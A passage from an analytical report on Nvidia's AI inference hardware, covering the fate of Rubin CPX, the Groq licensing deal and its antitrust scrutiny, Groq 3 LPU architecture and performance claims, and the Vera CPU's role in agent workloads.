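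The guesses about memory are harder to judge. Digital Today reported that industry sources considered GDDR7 too slow and too small for prefill in real production, and that its supply was unstable. The first point may well apply to large mixture-of-experts models with short prompts, but not to the million-token prompts Nvidia designed the chip for. Supply is a more credible problem, because gaming cards and Nvidia's workstation GPUs use the same memory. Buck mentioned neither problem. PC Gamer's *It looks like Nvidia's AI inference GPU won't see the light* cited a report in the Korean publication The Elec that the industry considered the project "effectively cancelled", apparently because suppliers saw too little activity in circuit boards for it. The report is evidence that work had stopped, but it doesn't explain why.

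### Reports of a second version

Around the end of August 2026, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Nvidia had restarted the project with a very different design and would begin production in the first quarter of 2027. *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the details. Kuo's information comes from research among suppliers, not from an Nvidia announcement.

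| | Rubin GPU | Rubin CPX as announced | Rubin CPX according to Kuo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB HBM4 | 128 GB GDDR7 | 168 GB HBM4 |
| 4-bit arithmetic, without skipping zeros | 33.3 petaFLOPS | 20 petaFLOPS | close to the Rubin GPU |
| Maximum power | 2,300 W | about 800 W (estimate) | 2,300 W |
| Connection to other GPUs | NVLink, 3.6 TB/s | PCIe, about 0.25 TB/s | NVLink, 1–1.5 TB/s |

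The redesign would fix the problem of the shared rack by giving the new chips their own racks, which customers could buy in modules of 64 chips, up to 256. Nvidia would recommend one CPX for each Rubin GPU but leave the number to the buyer. Within a tray, eight chips would share 1.34 terabytes of memory over NVLink, enough for most long prompts and their caches.

It would also give up most of what made the first version cheap. It would lose GDDR7 and the simple packaging that came with it, and would use as much power as a full Rubin GPU. It would essentially be a Rubin GPU with 42% less memory and slower connections. That could still save money on a large scale, especially if Kuo is right that reading input and building KV caches make up more than half of all inference work. His estimate is hard to reconcile with the coding-agent traffic, unless operators often fail to reuse their caches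 or most other inference has far more new input.

HBM is an odd choice for the redesigned CPX because it is in short supply. In August, Li (2026) reported in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that Nvidia was testing versions of its next GPU, Rubin Ultra, with much less HBM because there might not be enough in 2027. Prefill on the redesigned CPX would take less HBM than on Rubin GPUs, but the original CPX would have needed none. If Kuo's report is correct, Nvidia must have found GDDR7 either a worse substitute than it had expected or just as hard to get as HBM.

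The latest report appears to contradict Kuo's. On 17 November 2026, *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026), a short item on the small Hungarian news site HardverFokusz.hu, reported that Nvidia had confirmed at a supercomputing conference that Rubin CPX was cancelled. The item contains no quotation. Both reports could be true if Nvidia meant only the 2025 design, but it may have dropped the new version as well. According to both reports, the cheap GDDR7 chip announced in September 2025 will not go on sale.

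## The Groq deal: buying a second architecture by licence

Nvidia replaced Rubin CPX on its roadmap with a chip designed by Groq, a chip startup founded in 2016. On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia. Nvidia got a second kind of AI processor without buying Groq, and the US Justice Department has been investigating whether it chose a licence to avoid a merger review.

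### What Nvidia paid for

Groq called the licence non-exclusive, so it can license the same technology to others. Its founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other team members would join Nvidia. Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and keep running its cloud service, GroqCloud. The announcement did not include a price.

The widely quoted figure of $20 billion came from CNBC, which reported that Nvidia was buying Groq. According to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025), CNBC's main source was Alex Davis, the head of an investment firm with a stake in Groq. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives a lower total of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and the rest due within a year. In August, Nvidia (2026) reported that it had since paid another $2.9 billion and still owed just under $1 billion. The Next Web's *The Justice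 Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* suggests that the $20 billion figure may include the value of the hiring arrangement, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

Nvidia states in its annual report that it bought no shares, existing products or customer contracts. It hired "certain Groq employees", without saying how many, while Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write that it hired most of the team. Nvidia valued the technology at $2.5 billion, based on what recreating it would cost. It recorded $14.4 billion, about 85% of the price, as goodwill, which is the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to any particular asset. Nvidia attributes the goodwill mainly to the workforce and to future development of the technology.

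### Groq before the deal

Groq had brought only one generation of its language processing unit (LPU) to market. According to Patel and colleagues, the design went to the factory in 2020 on GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometre process. By then, most competing AI chips used TSMC's 7-nanometre process, which fits far more transistors into the same area. The older process was sensible for a first chip meant to prove the architecture, and it let Groq advertise that American factories could make and package the whole chip.

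Groq meant its second-generation chip to close the gap and designed it for a 4-nanometre process at Samsung, which was also an investor. But the links that carry data between chips could not reach their advertised speed of 112 gigabits per second, and Groq never shipped it. The fault was serious because each LPU has so little memory that operators have to spread a large model over hundreds of them, which constantly exchange data.

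Groq was therefore still relying on its 2020 chip while the leading accelerators were moving to 3-nanometre processes. Even so, investors valued the company at $2.8 billion in August 2024 and at more than twice that in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Acquires Tech and Talent From Inference Chip Maker Groq*. Constellation Research puts the later valuation at nearly $7 billion, so Nvidia paid roughly two and a half times that amount.

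Groq also had a third-generation chip, designed for Samsung's SF4 process, with 500 megabytes of built-in memory, up from 230 in the first. It appears to have fixed the faulty links. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia had no part in the design.

Nvidia could present the Groq 3 LPU on 16 March 2026, less than three months after the deal, because it didn't have to design a chip, which takes years. Even the rack it showed that day was very close to Groq's earlier server design, and Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to change it before shipping. The licence also saved time because it gave Nvidia the designs and the engineers at once, while an acquisition would have had to wait for regulators.

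Jensen Huang told Stratechery that the two companies had also started working to combine Groq's chips with Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems "maybe six months earlier" than the deal. That would be around June 2025, a month or so after he had warned the same interviewer about the drawbacks of dividing a data centre between different architectures. The date is only a rough recollection, but it suggests that Nvidia was exploring an exception to its one-architecture advice almost as soon as Huang had given it.

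### Why Nvidia didn't build its own

Huang compared Groq with Mellanox, whose network equipment now runs part of Nvidia's computing software. He told Stratechery that NVLink would not be possible on its present scale without running software in the network, and that Nvidia doesn't mind where a calculation happens as long as the application runs faster. This describes Nvidia's engineering well, but Groq had been selling a replacement for GPUs, whereas Mellanox's products supported them.

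Nvidia could have afforded to develop such a chip itself, but it lacked the time. By its own valuation, recreating Groq's technology would have cost $2.5 billion, about a seventh of the $17 billion it paid. But a chip started from scratch in 2025 would have arrived years later, and Huang believed that coding agents had already made very fast tokens worth paying for. The deal cost about seven weeks of Nvidia's profit in that financial year, so if he was right about demand, even a short delay could have cost more.

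Engineers were also scarce. According to Ian Buck, Nvidia had to drop Rubin CPX to make room for a processor Groq had already designed, so it would have struggled to design its own at the same time.

Nvidia could have bought finished LPUs from Groq for much less, but it would have depended on a small company with a poor record of delivering new chips. Huang wanted control of later generations, and said Nvidia would take the architecture and "evolve it from here". Patel and colleagues describe the planned LP40 as the first LPU that Nvidia will design in close coordination with its GPUs. TSMC will manufacture it, and it will support NVLink.

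Nvidia's critics suspect that it also wanted to remove a rival. The accounts can't show whether they are right. Goodwill is whatever remains of the price after the buyer has valued the assets, so it would include anything Nvidia paid to keep Groq's engineers away from a competitor.

### The antitrust question

In the United States, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can try to block it. The 2026 threshold is $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026), and Nvidia paid more than a hundred times that. When a large company instead hires a startup's best people and licenses its technology, it often avoids this formal review, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Lawyers call this a reverse acqui-hire.

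Patel and colleagues think regulators would probably have stopped Nvidia from buying Groq outright, given Nvidia's share of the market. Techzine's *Nvidia pays Groq $20B without technically acquiring it* notes that regulators had stopped Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm for $40 billion, when Nvidia was a much smaller company. Arm is a weak precedent, as Techzine accepts, because Groq was never more than a promising startup. A review might have ended in approval, but it would have taken time, and Nvidia wanted to sell the LPU in 2026.

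The Justice Department opened its investigation soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Nvidia responded that Groq was "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The Next Web points out that this response defends the result but doesn't explain why Nvidia structured the deal as it did.

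Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine reverse acqui-hires in general. In March the FTC's top antitrust official said that such deals appeared to have no purpose except to avoid reporting, according to *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026). In June, Ferguson was still asking the public whether the current reporting requirements capture these deals, although he told MLex (2026) that the billion-dollar ones made him "a little nervous".

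Failing to report a merger breaks the law even if the merger harms nobody. Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Huang in March that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name". They rely on a federal rule under which the agencies ignore any device that companies use to avoid reporting and judge the transaction by its substance. In substance, Nvidia took the technology, the founder, the president and most of the team. Its accounts are also consistent with an acquisition, because they record goodwill from the deal, and under Nvidia's accounting policy goodwill comes from buying a business rather than a single asset. This evidence is only suggestive, because accountants and merger lawyers define a business differently.

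Nvidia has combined licensing with hiring more than once. In September 2025 it licensed technology from Enfabrica, a startup that connects large numbers of AI chips, and hired its chief executive. It later paid $6 billion to license technology from Poolside, an AI company, and hired 109 of its staff. The Next Web argues that regulators may care more about this pattern than about any single deal.

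The main argument in Nvidia's favour is that merger law generally depends on whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. Groq still exists, and its former engineers can leave Nvidia whenever they like. The rule against evasion also depends on the purpose of the deal, and Huang told Stratechery that Nvidia chose this structure because it didn't want Groq's cloud service. That is a good reason not to buy the whole company, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia didn't buy only the chip business, a purchase it would probably have had to report.

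Whether the deal harmed competition depends on how strong a rival Groq was. Warren and Blumenthal quote a Groq investor who said in 2024 that customers found Groq's chips much faster and cheaper than Nvidia's, but investors are hardly impartial. Patel and colleagues say that LPUs on their own are very fast but too expensive for serving models at scale. Huang similarly said that Groq couldn't deliver its results without Nvidia's GPUs.

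Even so, Groq could have become a serious rival by pairing its chips with another company's GPUs or by finding one very large customer. Warren and Blumenthal write that OpenAI was reportedly considering Groq's chips for some kinds of inference until the Nvidia deal ended the talks. OpenAI later agreed to take three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia.

In theory, the non-exclusive licence keeps these possibilities open, since another chipmaker could license the same designs. The senators reply that the designs are worth much less without the people who made them. Nvidia's accounts support their argument. Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion for the existing technology, which is all another licensee would get, and $14.4 billion mostly for the people and their future work.

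In Nvidia's favour, customers can now buy a combined system that neither company had offered alone. Investors also fund chip startups partly hoping to sell them to a larger company, so fewer startups might get funding if regulators made that harder. But requiring companies to report these deals would let regulators examine them without banning them, before the staff have moved and while stopping a deal is still practical. Once a startup's engineers have worked at Nvidia for months, a court can't restore the old company, and a fine may be the only remedy left.

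Europe's merger rules have a similar gap. The European Commission is encouraging member states to refer acqui-hires that fall below the usual thresholds, according to the law firm Torys (2026). The Next Web doubts that such referrals would cover a deal like Groq's, because neither a licence nor a round of hiring counts as a merger by itself.

### What became of Groq and other startups

The smaller companies in such deals have often done badly. In June 2025, Meta paid over $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. Google, Scale AI's largest customer, and many others cut ties because they saw it as part of a competitor, and within weeks Scale AI dismissed 200 employees (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026). In July, Google hired the founders and researchers of Windsurf, a coding startup, and another company soon bought what remained.

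Groq kept more than Windsurf did. It still has its cloud service and can license its designs. Huang said in March 2026 that the cloud business was doing really well. The Next Web reports that Groq has since been raising $650 million to rebuild. It wouldn't need to raise money if it had kept most of the $13 billion payment, so much of that probably went to its shareholders and staff. Techzine expects no new chip designs from Groq. If that is right, GroqCloud will eventually have to buy its chips from another company, quite possibly Nvidia.

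Two former Groq stockholders have sued the company's directors and a former officer in Delaware, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. They allege that the directors handed Groq's technology and engineers to Nvidia without a stockholder vote or any process for getting the best price. If they are right, the deal's structure let the board avoid scrutiny from stockholders as well as regulators.

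The deal is still an attractive example for founders of other inference startups, because Nvidia paid $17 billion to a company whose only chip on the market was five years old. Nvidia is already in talks with Rebellions, a Korean inference chip maker that The Next Web describes as outside the reach of US merger review.

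## The Groq 3 LPU and how it shares work with GPUs

Nvidia sells the chip it took over from Groq as the Groq 3 LPU, or LP30. The chip keeps its working data in SRAM and can produce tokens for a single user much faster than a GPU, but it holds so little data that a very large model needs thousands of LPUs. Nvidia therefore offers LPUs as an addition to its GPUs. It puts 256 LPUs in a rack called LPX, and a nearby rack of Rubin GPUs does the work that needs more memory.

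### A chip that runs to a timetable

The design dates from *Think Fast*, a paper Groq presented in 2020 at ISCA, a leading conference on computer architecture. Igor Arsovski, formerly Groq's chief architect and now at Nvidia, reused the title when he presented the Groq 3 LPU at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

Groq divided its chip into strips, called slices, that each do one kind of operation, whereas most processors have many similar cores that can each do every kind. As Patel and colleagues explain, memory slices load and store data, switch slices rearrange it, matrix slices multiply, and vector slices handle simpler steps such as additions. Data flows sideways from slice to slice in pieces of 320 bytes. Numbers can leave memory, pass through the multipliers and come back as a result in one continuous stream.

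The LPU has no caches, no branch prediction and no way of reordering instructions while it runs. In other processors, these features raise the average speed by guessing what a program will need next. When a guess is wrong, the program waits, so nobody can predict exactly how long a step will take. On the LPU, the compiler (the software that turns a model into instructions) sets in advance the clock cycle on which each piece of data moves and each calculation starts.

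The schedule also covers the connections between chips. An LPU sends data on a scheduled cycle, and the receiving chip uses it on the cycle when it arrives. On most networks, a chip must first find a free link, check that the receiver is ready and wait if another transfer is in the way. According to NVIDIA, the hardware corrects for small differences between the chips' clocks, so hundreds of LPUs can keep to one schedule. As soon as an LPU has finished 320 bytes of a result, it can send them while it calculates the rest.

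The software can also request more current just before the chips' workload rises, which reduces dips in the power supply by 60%, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026).

All this makes the chip less flexible, because someone has to compile a complete plan for every model. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) reports that Groq built the first version for convolutional networks, an older kind of model used mainly for images, and later adapted it to language models. TileRT has a similar drawback on GPUs, but GPU owners can go back to ordinary kernels when a new kind of model appears. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia has since added LPUs to CUDA. This gives developers familiar tools, though it probably doesn't mean that existing GPU kernels will run on a chip that leaves scheduling to the compiler.

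### Fast memory, but very little of it

The LPU has no HBM. Its 500 megabytes of SRAM take up much of the chip, and Patel and colleagues note that the circuits for multiplying matrices occupy only a very small area. Those circuits perform about 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly a fifteenth of a Rubin GPU's rate. Groq's 2020 chip performed 0.75 quadrillion with just under half the memory, so the design has grown only modestly, mostly because of a newer manufacturing process.

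The table compares the chips and their racks. The figures for the NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, are 72 times those for one GPU.

| | Rubin GPU | Groq 3 LPU | NVL72 rack | LPX rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 1 | 72 | 256 |
| HBM or SRAM | 288 GB | 0.5 GB | 20.7 TB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 150 TB/s | 1.6 PB/s | about 40 PB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 17.5 quadrillion | 1.2 quadrillion | 1,260 quadrillion | 315 quadrillion |
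| Time to read the whole memory | 13 ms | 3.3 µs | 13 ms | about 3.3 µs |

One Rubin GPU holds as much data as 576 LPUs, which would fill more than two LPX racks. The LPX rack has about 25 times the bandwidth of the NVL72 but less than a hundredth of its fast memory. According to NVIDIA's product page, the LPX rack also has up to 12 terabytes of DDR5 memory, but this is far slower, and reading the weights from it for every token would lose the LPU's main advantage, its bandwidth.

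Because each chip holds so little data, the connections between chips matter a lot. In March, Nvidia showed a rack with 32 trays of eight LPUs. Patel and colleagues expected the production version to have 16 trays of 16. Each LPU would have a direct link to the other 15 in its tray and to one LPU in each of the other trays, so data could get from any chip in the rack to any other in at most two hops.

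### The decode calculation for LPUs

One Rubin GPU takes 1.4 milliseconds to read the weights of the 31-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections, which limits a single user to about 710 tokens per second.

The same weights fill 62 LPUs. These chips all read their shares at the same time, so the reading takes only as long as one chip needs to read its own memory:

$$t_{\text{read}} = \frac{500\ \text{MB}}{150\ \text{TB/s}} \approx 3.3\ \text{µs}$$

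The arithmetic takes the 62 chips about 0.8 microseconds, and they can do it while they read from memory. If nothing else took time, a user would receive 300,000 tokens per second. No system comes close to that, because other delays now limit the speed instead of memory bandwidth.

Communication takes much longer. When several chips share every layer of a model, they usually have to combine their partial results twice per layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward part. Tom's Hardware gives a chip-to-chip delay of 350 nanoseconds for the LPX. If each exchange took only that long, the 120 exchanges in a 60-layer model would take 42 microseconds, nearly 13 times as long as reading the weights, and the limit would fall to about 24,000 tokens per second. Real exchanges take longer because they combine results from many chips, and some results travel more than one hop.

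SRAM is therefore only part of the reason LPUs are fast. The 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack could together read this model's weights in 20 microseconds, enough for 50,000 tokens per second. They fall far short of that because starting and synchronising the work takes so long. For a model of this size, the LPU's timetable probably matters at least as much as its bandwidth.

Serving many users with LPUs alone is so expensive because the chips have little memory. With the model loaded, an LPX rack of 256 LPUs has 97 gigabytes left for KV caches. On the earlier assumptions of 100 kilobytes per token and 8,192 tokens per user, this is enough for 118 users, whereas a single Rubin GPU has room for about 310. If each user has 100,000 tokens of text, the rack can hold nine users and the GPU 25.

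### Dividing each layer between GPUs and LPUs

For large models, Nvidia's solution is to split decode itself. The GPUs do all the prefill, as before. For each new token they then run the attention part of every layer, while the LPUs run the feed-forward part. This is attention–FFN disaggregation, where FFN stands for feed-forward network. Patel and colleagues trace the technique to two earlier systems, MegaScale-Infer and Step-3. In a mixture-of-experts model, a token passes through each layer like this:

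1. The GPU that holds the user's KV cache runs attention over the text so far.
2. The model's router, a small calculation within the layer, chooses the experts for this token.
3. The GPU sends its intermediate result over Ethernet to the LPUs that hold those experts. GPUs don't follow the LPUs' timetable, so an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits, links the two.
4. The LPUs run the experts.
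5. The results go back to the same GPU, which combines them and starts on the next layer.

Nvidia's Dynamo software manages this loop too. A model with 40 layers needs 40 round trips for every token, according to The Cryptonomist (2026). NVIDIA later described one trip for each layer with full attention, which would mean fewer trips in some models. The LPUs can presumably run layers that use only recent text without the GPUs, because those layers need little cache.

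Attention suits GPUs because its KV caches take up a large and changing amount of memory. The feed-forward part has fixed weights and needs no record of earlier tokens, so its computation is easier to plan in advance.

It also accounts for nearly all the parameters in a large mixture-of-experts model, with 97.7% in DeepSeek R1 and 98.9% in Kimi K2, according to The Cryptonomist. With these weights on LPUs, the GPUs can use almost all their memory for caches and serve more users at once. The gain is fairly small on an NVL72 rack, however, because even a model with two trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up only about a tenth of the memory.

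The gain in speed is larger, because GPUs run experts inefficiently. A Rubin GPU can do 800 operations for each byte it reads, so it has to use each 8-bit weight for 400 tokens before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. An LPU can do only eight operations per byte, so four tokens are enough. If a model uses eight of 128 experts for each token, as the smaller Gemma 4 does, an average expert receives a sixteenth of the tokens in a batch. A GPU would then need 6,400 users to keep its arithmetic units busy with these experts, while an LPU would need 64. This difference matters most for fast services, which have to use small batches and are where Nvidia wants to use LPUs.

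Reading the weights can also take up much of the time available. If a model has two trillion parameters at one byte each, and the users in a batch together need nearly all its experts, an NVL72 rack would spend 1.3 milliseconds per step reading weights. To give each user 400 tokens per second without speculative decoding, the rack has only 2.5 milliseconds for the whole step. The LPUs would read the same weights in a few microseconds.

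But holding two terabytes of weights takes 4,000 LPUs, or nearly 16 racks. Even the feed-forward layers of DeepSeek R1, with 669 billion parameters, would need six racks. More Than Moore repeats an unconfirmed estimate of 600 watts per LPU. At that rate, 4,000 LPUs would use 2.4 megawatts, about as much as a dozen NVL72 racks, which Patel and colleagues estimated at 190 kilowatts each.

A purchase of this size makes sense only if many GPU racks share one set of LPUs. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in March that Groq's chips could make up as much as 25% of an installation. If he meant a quarter of the power, the 4,000 LPUs would work with nearly 40 racks of GPUs. Only operators with many customers for fast tokens could keep such a system busy.

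The choice of experts is also hard to schedule in advance, as the LPU requires, because it changes with every token. ServeTheHome mentions this problem but doesn't explain how Nvidia handles it. Nvidia could reserve time for each expert, but some of that time would be wasted when few tokens arrive, making the LPUs less efficient in practice than their specifications suggest.

### Keeping both racks busy

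If all the users' tokens moved through the system together, the GPUs and LPUs would each wait while the other worked, and both would wait while data crossed the network. To avoid this, the software splits the batch into small groups. While the LPUs run the feed-forward part for one group, the GPUs run attention for another, and then the groups swap. Patel and colleagues call this ping-pong pipeline parallelism.

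Two groups are enough only if attention and the feed-forward part take equally long and the transfers take no time. In general, a group needs the time for attention ($t_a$), the time for the feed-forward part ($t_f$) and two transfers ($t_c$ each) to get through a layer. To keep the slower kind of chip working all the time, the number of groups $m$ has to satisfy

$$m \ge \frac{t_a + t_f + 2t_c}{\max(t_a, t_f)}$$

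If attention and the feed-forward part take 10 microseconds each and a transfer takes 5, three groups will do.

This keeps the chips busy but doesn't shorten each user's wait for transfers. In the example, a token spends 30 microseconds in each layer, so a model with 60 layers takes 1.8 milliseconds per token. Each user receives at most about 560 tokens per second, and transfers account for a third of the wait no matter how many groups there are. With a slow network, transfers could take more time than the LPUs save. NVIDIA says on its product page that the connection reduces latency "to near zero", but that can't be true of a path through an FPGA and an Ethernet network. An independent measurement of the delay would be more useful.

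### Other ways to combine the chips

The LPUs can instead run the small draft model in speculative decoding, while the GPUs run the large model that checks the drafts. Each rack keeps its own model's KV cache, and only draft tokens and the results of the check cross the network. The racks exchange data once per set of drafts instead of at every layer, so a slow connection matters much less.

Patel and colleagues estimate that the draft model needs tens of gigabytes of memory plus a cache, compared with hundreds of megabytes for one feed-forward network, and expect the LPUs to also use the DDR5 memory attached to the FPGAs. The GPUs still have to run the whole large model. If they take 4 milliseconds to check each set of drafts and keep two tokens on average, the user gets at most 500 tokens per second, even if drafting takes no time. Faster drafting would allow longer drafts, but later guesses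 in a draft are less likely to be right.

If the model is small enough, the LPUs can do all the decoding. The GPUs process the prompt and send the KV cache to the LPUs once per turn of the conversation.

| Arrangement | Work for the GPUs | Work for the LPUs | Data between the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split between prefill and decode | Prefill | All of decode | KV cache, once per turn |
| Split within decode | Prefill and attention | Feed-forward layers | Intermediate results, at every layer or every full-attention layer |
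| Draft model | The whole large model | A small draft model | Draft tokens, once per set |

### What the speed tests measured

The first independent test appeared in August 2026. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ran Gemma 4 31B on an LPX system with 100,000 tokens of context and measured a median of 3,431 output tokens per second. The next-fastest public service reached 870. ServeTheHome thinks that service ran on a Cerebras CS-3, though Nvidia didn't name the service.

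The test conditions favoured Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware, Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests one after another to a private endpoint not yet open to customers, so the LPUs served one user at a time. The public services were also handling other customers' requests. (Tom's Hardware says the endpoint ran through Google Cloud, while Nvidia says the hardware is in its own data centres. Both could be true if Google only forwarded the requests.) The fourfold lead therefore compares the LPX at its fastest with other systems in normal use. A fair test would measure all of them with the same number of users.

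The result is still nearly five times the 710 tokens per second that memory bandwidth allows a single Rubin GPU without speculative decoding. At this speed, an agent that writes 5,000 tokens in one step would need 1.5 seconds. It would need 83 seconds at about 60 tokens per second, which Nvidia says is the speed of the most popular agentic tools. Artificial Analysis and Nvidia tested the model's output and found no loss of quality.

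Artificial Analysis repeated the test with only 10,000 tokens of context and measured 3,382 tokens per second, practically the same speed. This is expected given the rack's bandwidth. If 100,000 tokens produce a 10-gigabyte cache, as assumed earlier, a full LPX rack can read it in about a quarter of a microsecond. Reading the same cache on a single Rubin GPU would make each step about a third longer.

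Nvidia's own tests gave higher speeds. On SPEED-Bench, a set that includes coding questions, the median was 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the tasks ran at more than 5,520. A demonstration at Hot Chips reached 10,996, which Arsovski described as "self-reported". A chip with a fixed timetable should take nearly the same time for every step, so the large differences suggest the system used speculative decoding, which produces more tokens per step when the text is easy to predict, as code often is.

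These tests measured speed but not cost. Gemma 4 31B needs at least 62 LPUs, and they produced 3,431 tokens per second for one user. By the calculation in the first section, a single Rubin GPU could produce up to 4,700 tokens per second in total for eight users with shorter texts. The LPUs apparently did all the decoding, since the model fits in one LPX rack and NVIDIA credits the LPUs' schedule with speeding up attention as well. The tests therefore don't show how well GPUs and LPUs work together within a layer.

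### The claim of 35 times more throughput

At the launch in March, Nvidia said that Vera Rubin NVL72 racks combined with LPX would deliver up to 35 times higher throughput per megawatt for models with a trillion parameters or more. According to Nvidia's technical post, the comparison is with the GB200 NVL72, the first rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, when each user receives 400 tokens per second. It uses a mixture-of-experts model with two trillion parameters and a context of 400,000 tokens. Nvidia's product page describes the performance as projected.

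The claim therefore compares new GPUs plus LPUs with old GPUs alone, and much of the gain may come from the new GPUs. The cloud company CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1 without LPUs and measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt on a Vera Rubin NVL72 as on a GB200 NVL72, at the same speed per user. If the same factor applied to Nvidia's example, the LPUs would contribute the remaining factor of 3.5. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that, on recorded coding-agent traffic, the new GPUs alone had 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 NVL72, a newer rack than the GB200. The two measurements use different models and baselines, so neither shows how much the LPUs contribute, but they do show that it is far less than a factor of 35.

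The ratio also depends heavily on the chosen speed. A GPU rack's throughput falls so steeply near its top speed that comparing against it there can give almost any ratio. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* gives Nvidia's figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Blackwell racks stayed below 180 tokens per second per user, and Vera Rubin reached about 280. Nvidia's comparison at 400 therefore uses a speed that neither GPU rack reached in that test. Customers who need such speeds may still find LPX worth buying, but those who need only 100 tokens per second would gain far less than 35-fold.

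Nvidia's comparison of LPX with its current GPUs at Hot Chips is more informative about the LPUs themselves. ServeTheHome reports an improvement of up to five times at the highest speeds per user. Moving more work to LPUs let the system serve each user faster but lowered its total efficiency. GPUs alone were still best for cheap, slow output. This agrees with what Huang told Stratechery in March.

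For models with more than a trillion parameters, the LPX figures that Nvidia published in March and August are projections. The August figure is for a hypothetical version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, enlarged from 120 billion parameters to two trillion. Tom's Hardware notes that the Hot Chips presentation did not address performance at this scale, where memory capacity becomes the main constraint. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that analyses the graphics chip market, considers costs, the range of models and integration with Vera Rubin in large installations still to be tested. An independent test of a trillion-parameter model with many users at once would be far more useful to buyers than the Gemma result, because it would include the round trips at every layer.

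### Production, customers and later chips

LPX went into full production on schedule. In March, Huang gave its shipping date as both the third quarter and the second half of 2026, and on 24 August NVIDIA (2026) announced that LPX was in full production. Samsung makes the LP30, which needs neither HBM nor TSMC's scarce factory capacity.

Nebius, which rents out AI computing, was the first cloud provider to adopt LPX and plans to offer it through Token Factory, its service for running models. Groq's own cloud is due to be among the next to adopt it. Groq is working with Dell to install both LPX and Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, so it is becoming a customer for the technology it licensed to Nvidia. Nvidia also named CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as partners that day, but for its networking equipment and Vera CPUs.

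It is unclear how many LPX racks customers have received. Full production means only that Nvidia is making the product in quantity, and Nebius announced only a plan in August. Nvidia reported in its 17 November results that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped, but that doesn't show how many LPX racks have been delivered.

The next version, the LP35, will be a small update made with the same Samsung process. It will add Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, which would halve the number of chips a model needs, from 4,000 to about 2,000 in the two-trillion-parameter example. Patel and colleagues expect few other changes because Nvidia wants to release it quickly.

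The LP40 is a much larger change. It belongs to the Feynman generation, which is still due in 2028, according to Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). It replaces Groq's own connections with NVLink, which could shorten the round trips between GPUs and LPUs if Nvidia links the two directly. Patel and colleagues also describe a plan to stack DRAM from SK Hynix on the processor. The DRAM would be slightly slower than SRAM but hold much more, so a large model might no longer need thousands of chips.

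## The Vera CPU: a processor for the work agents do between model calls

A faster LPU shortens only the time an agent spends writing tokens. Agents also search files, run programs and query databases, and most of that work runs on CPUs. In March 2026 Nvidia launched Vera, a CPU for this work, which it sells in racks of 256 as well as alongside its GPUs. As heise's *Nvidia aims to become the largest processor provider* points out, Vera contains no AI accelerator as such and competes with ordinary server processors from Intel and AMD. It is part of the same change in strategy because Nvidia now wants to sell the whole machine around the GPU.

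### Which steps run on which chip

When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails a test, the work moves back and forth between the two kinds of processor.

| Step | Processor |
|---|---|
| The agent software assembles the prompt and converts it into tokens | CPU |
| The model reads the prompt and writes a command to search the code | GPU |
| The agent software checks the command and runs it | CPU |
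| The model reads the result and writes a correction | GPU |
| A compiler builds the corrected program, and the tests run | CPU |
| The model reads the test results and writes another correction or a final answer | GPU |

The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and installed programs, so that a mistake can't damage anything outside it. A research agent may query a database or a search engine, which often runs on another company's computers. An agent that operates a website or a desktop application needs a complete browser or desktop, and the CPU has to draw each screen for the model to process.

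*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. An average request took 4.3 minutes and led to about nine model calls and eleven tool calls. Model calls also involve some CPU work, such as converting text into tokens. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where this conversion took up to 49% of the wait for the first token, because the KV cache had removed most of the GPU's work.

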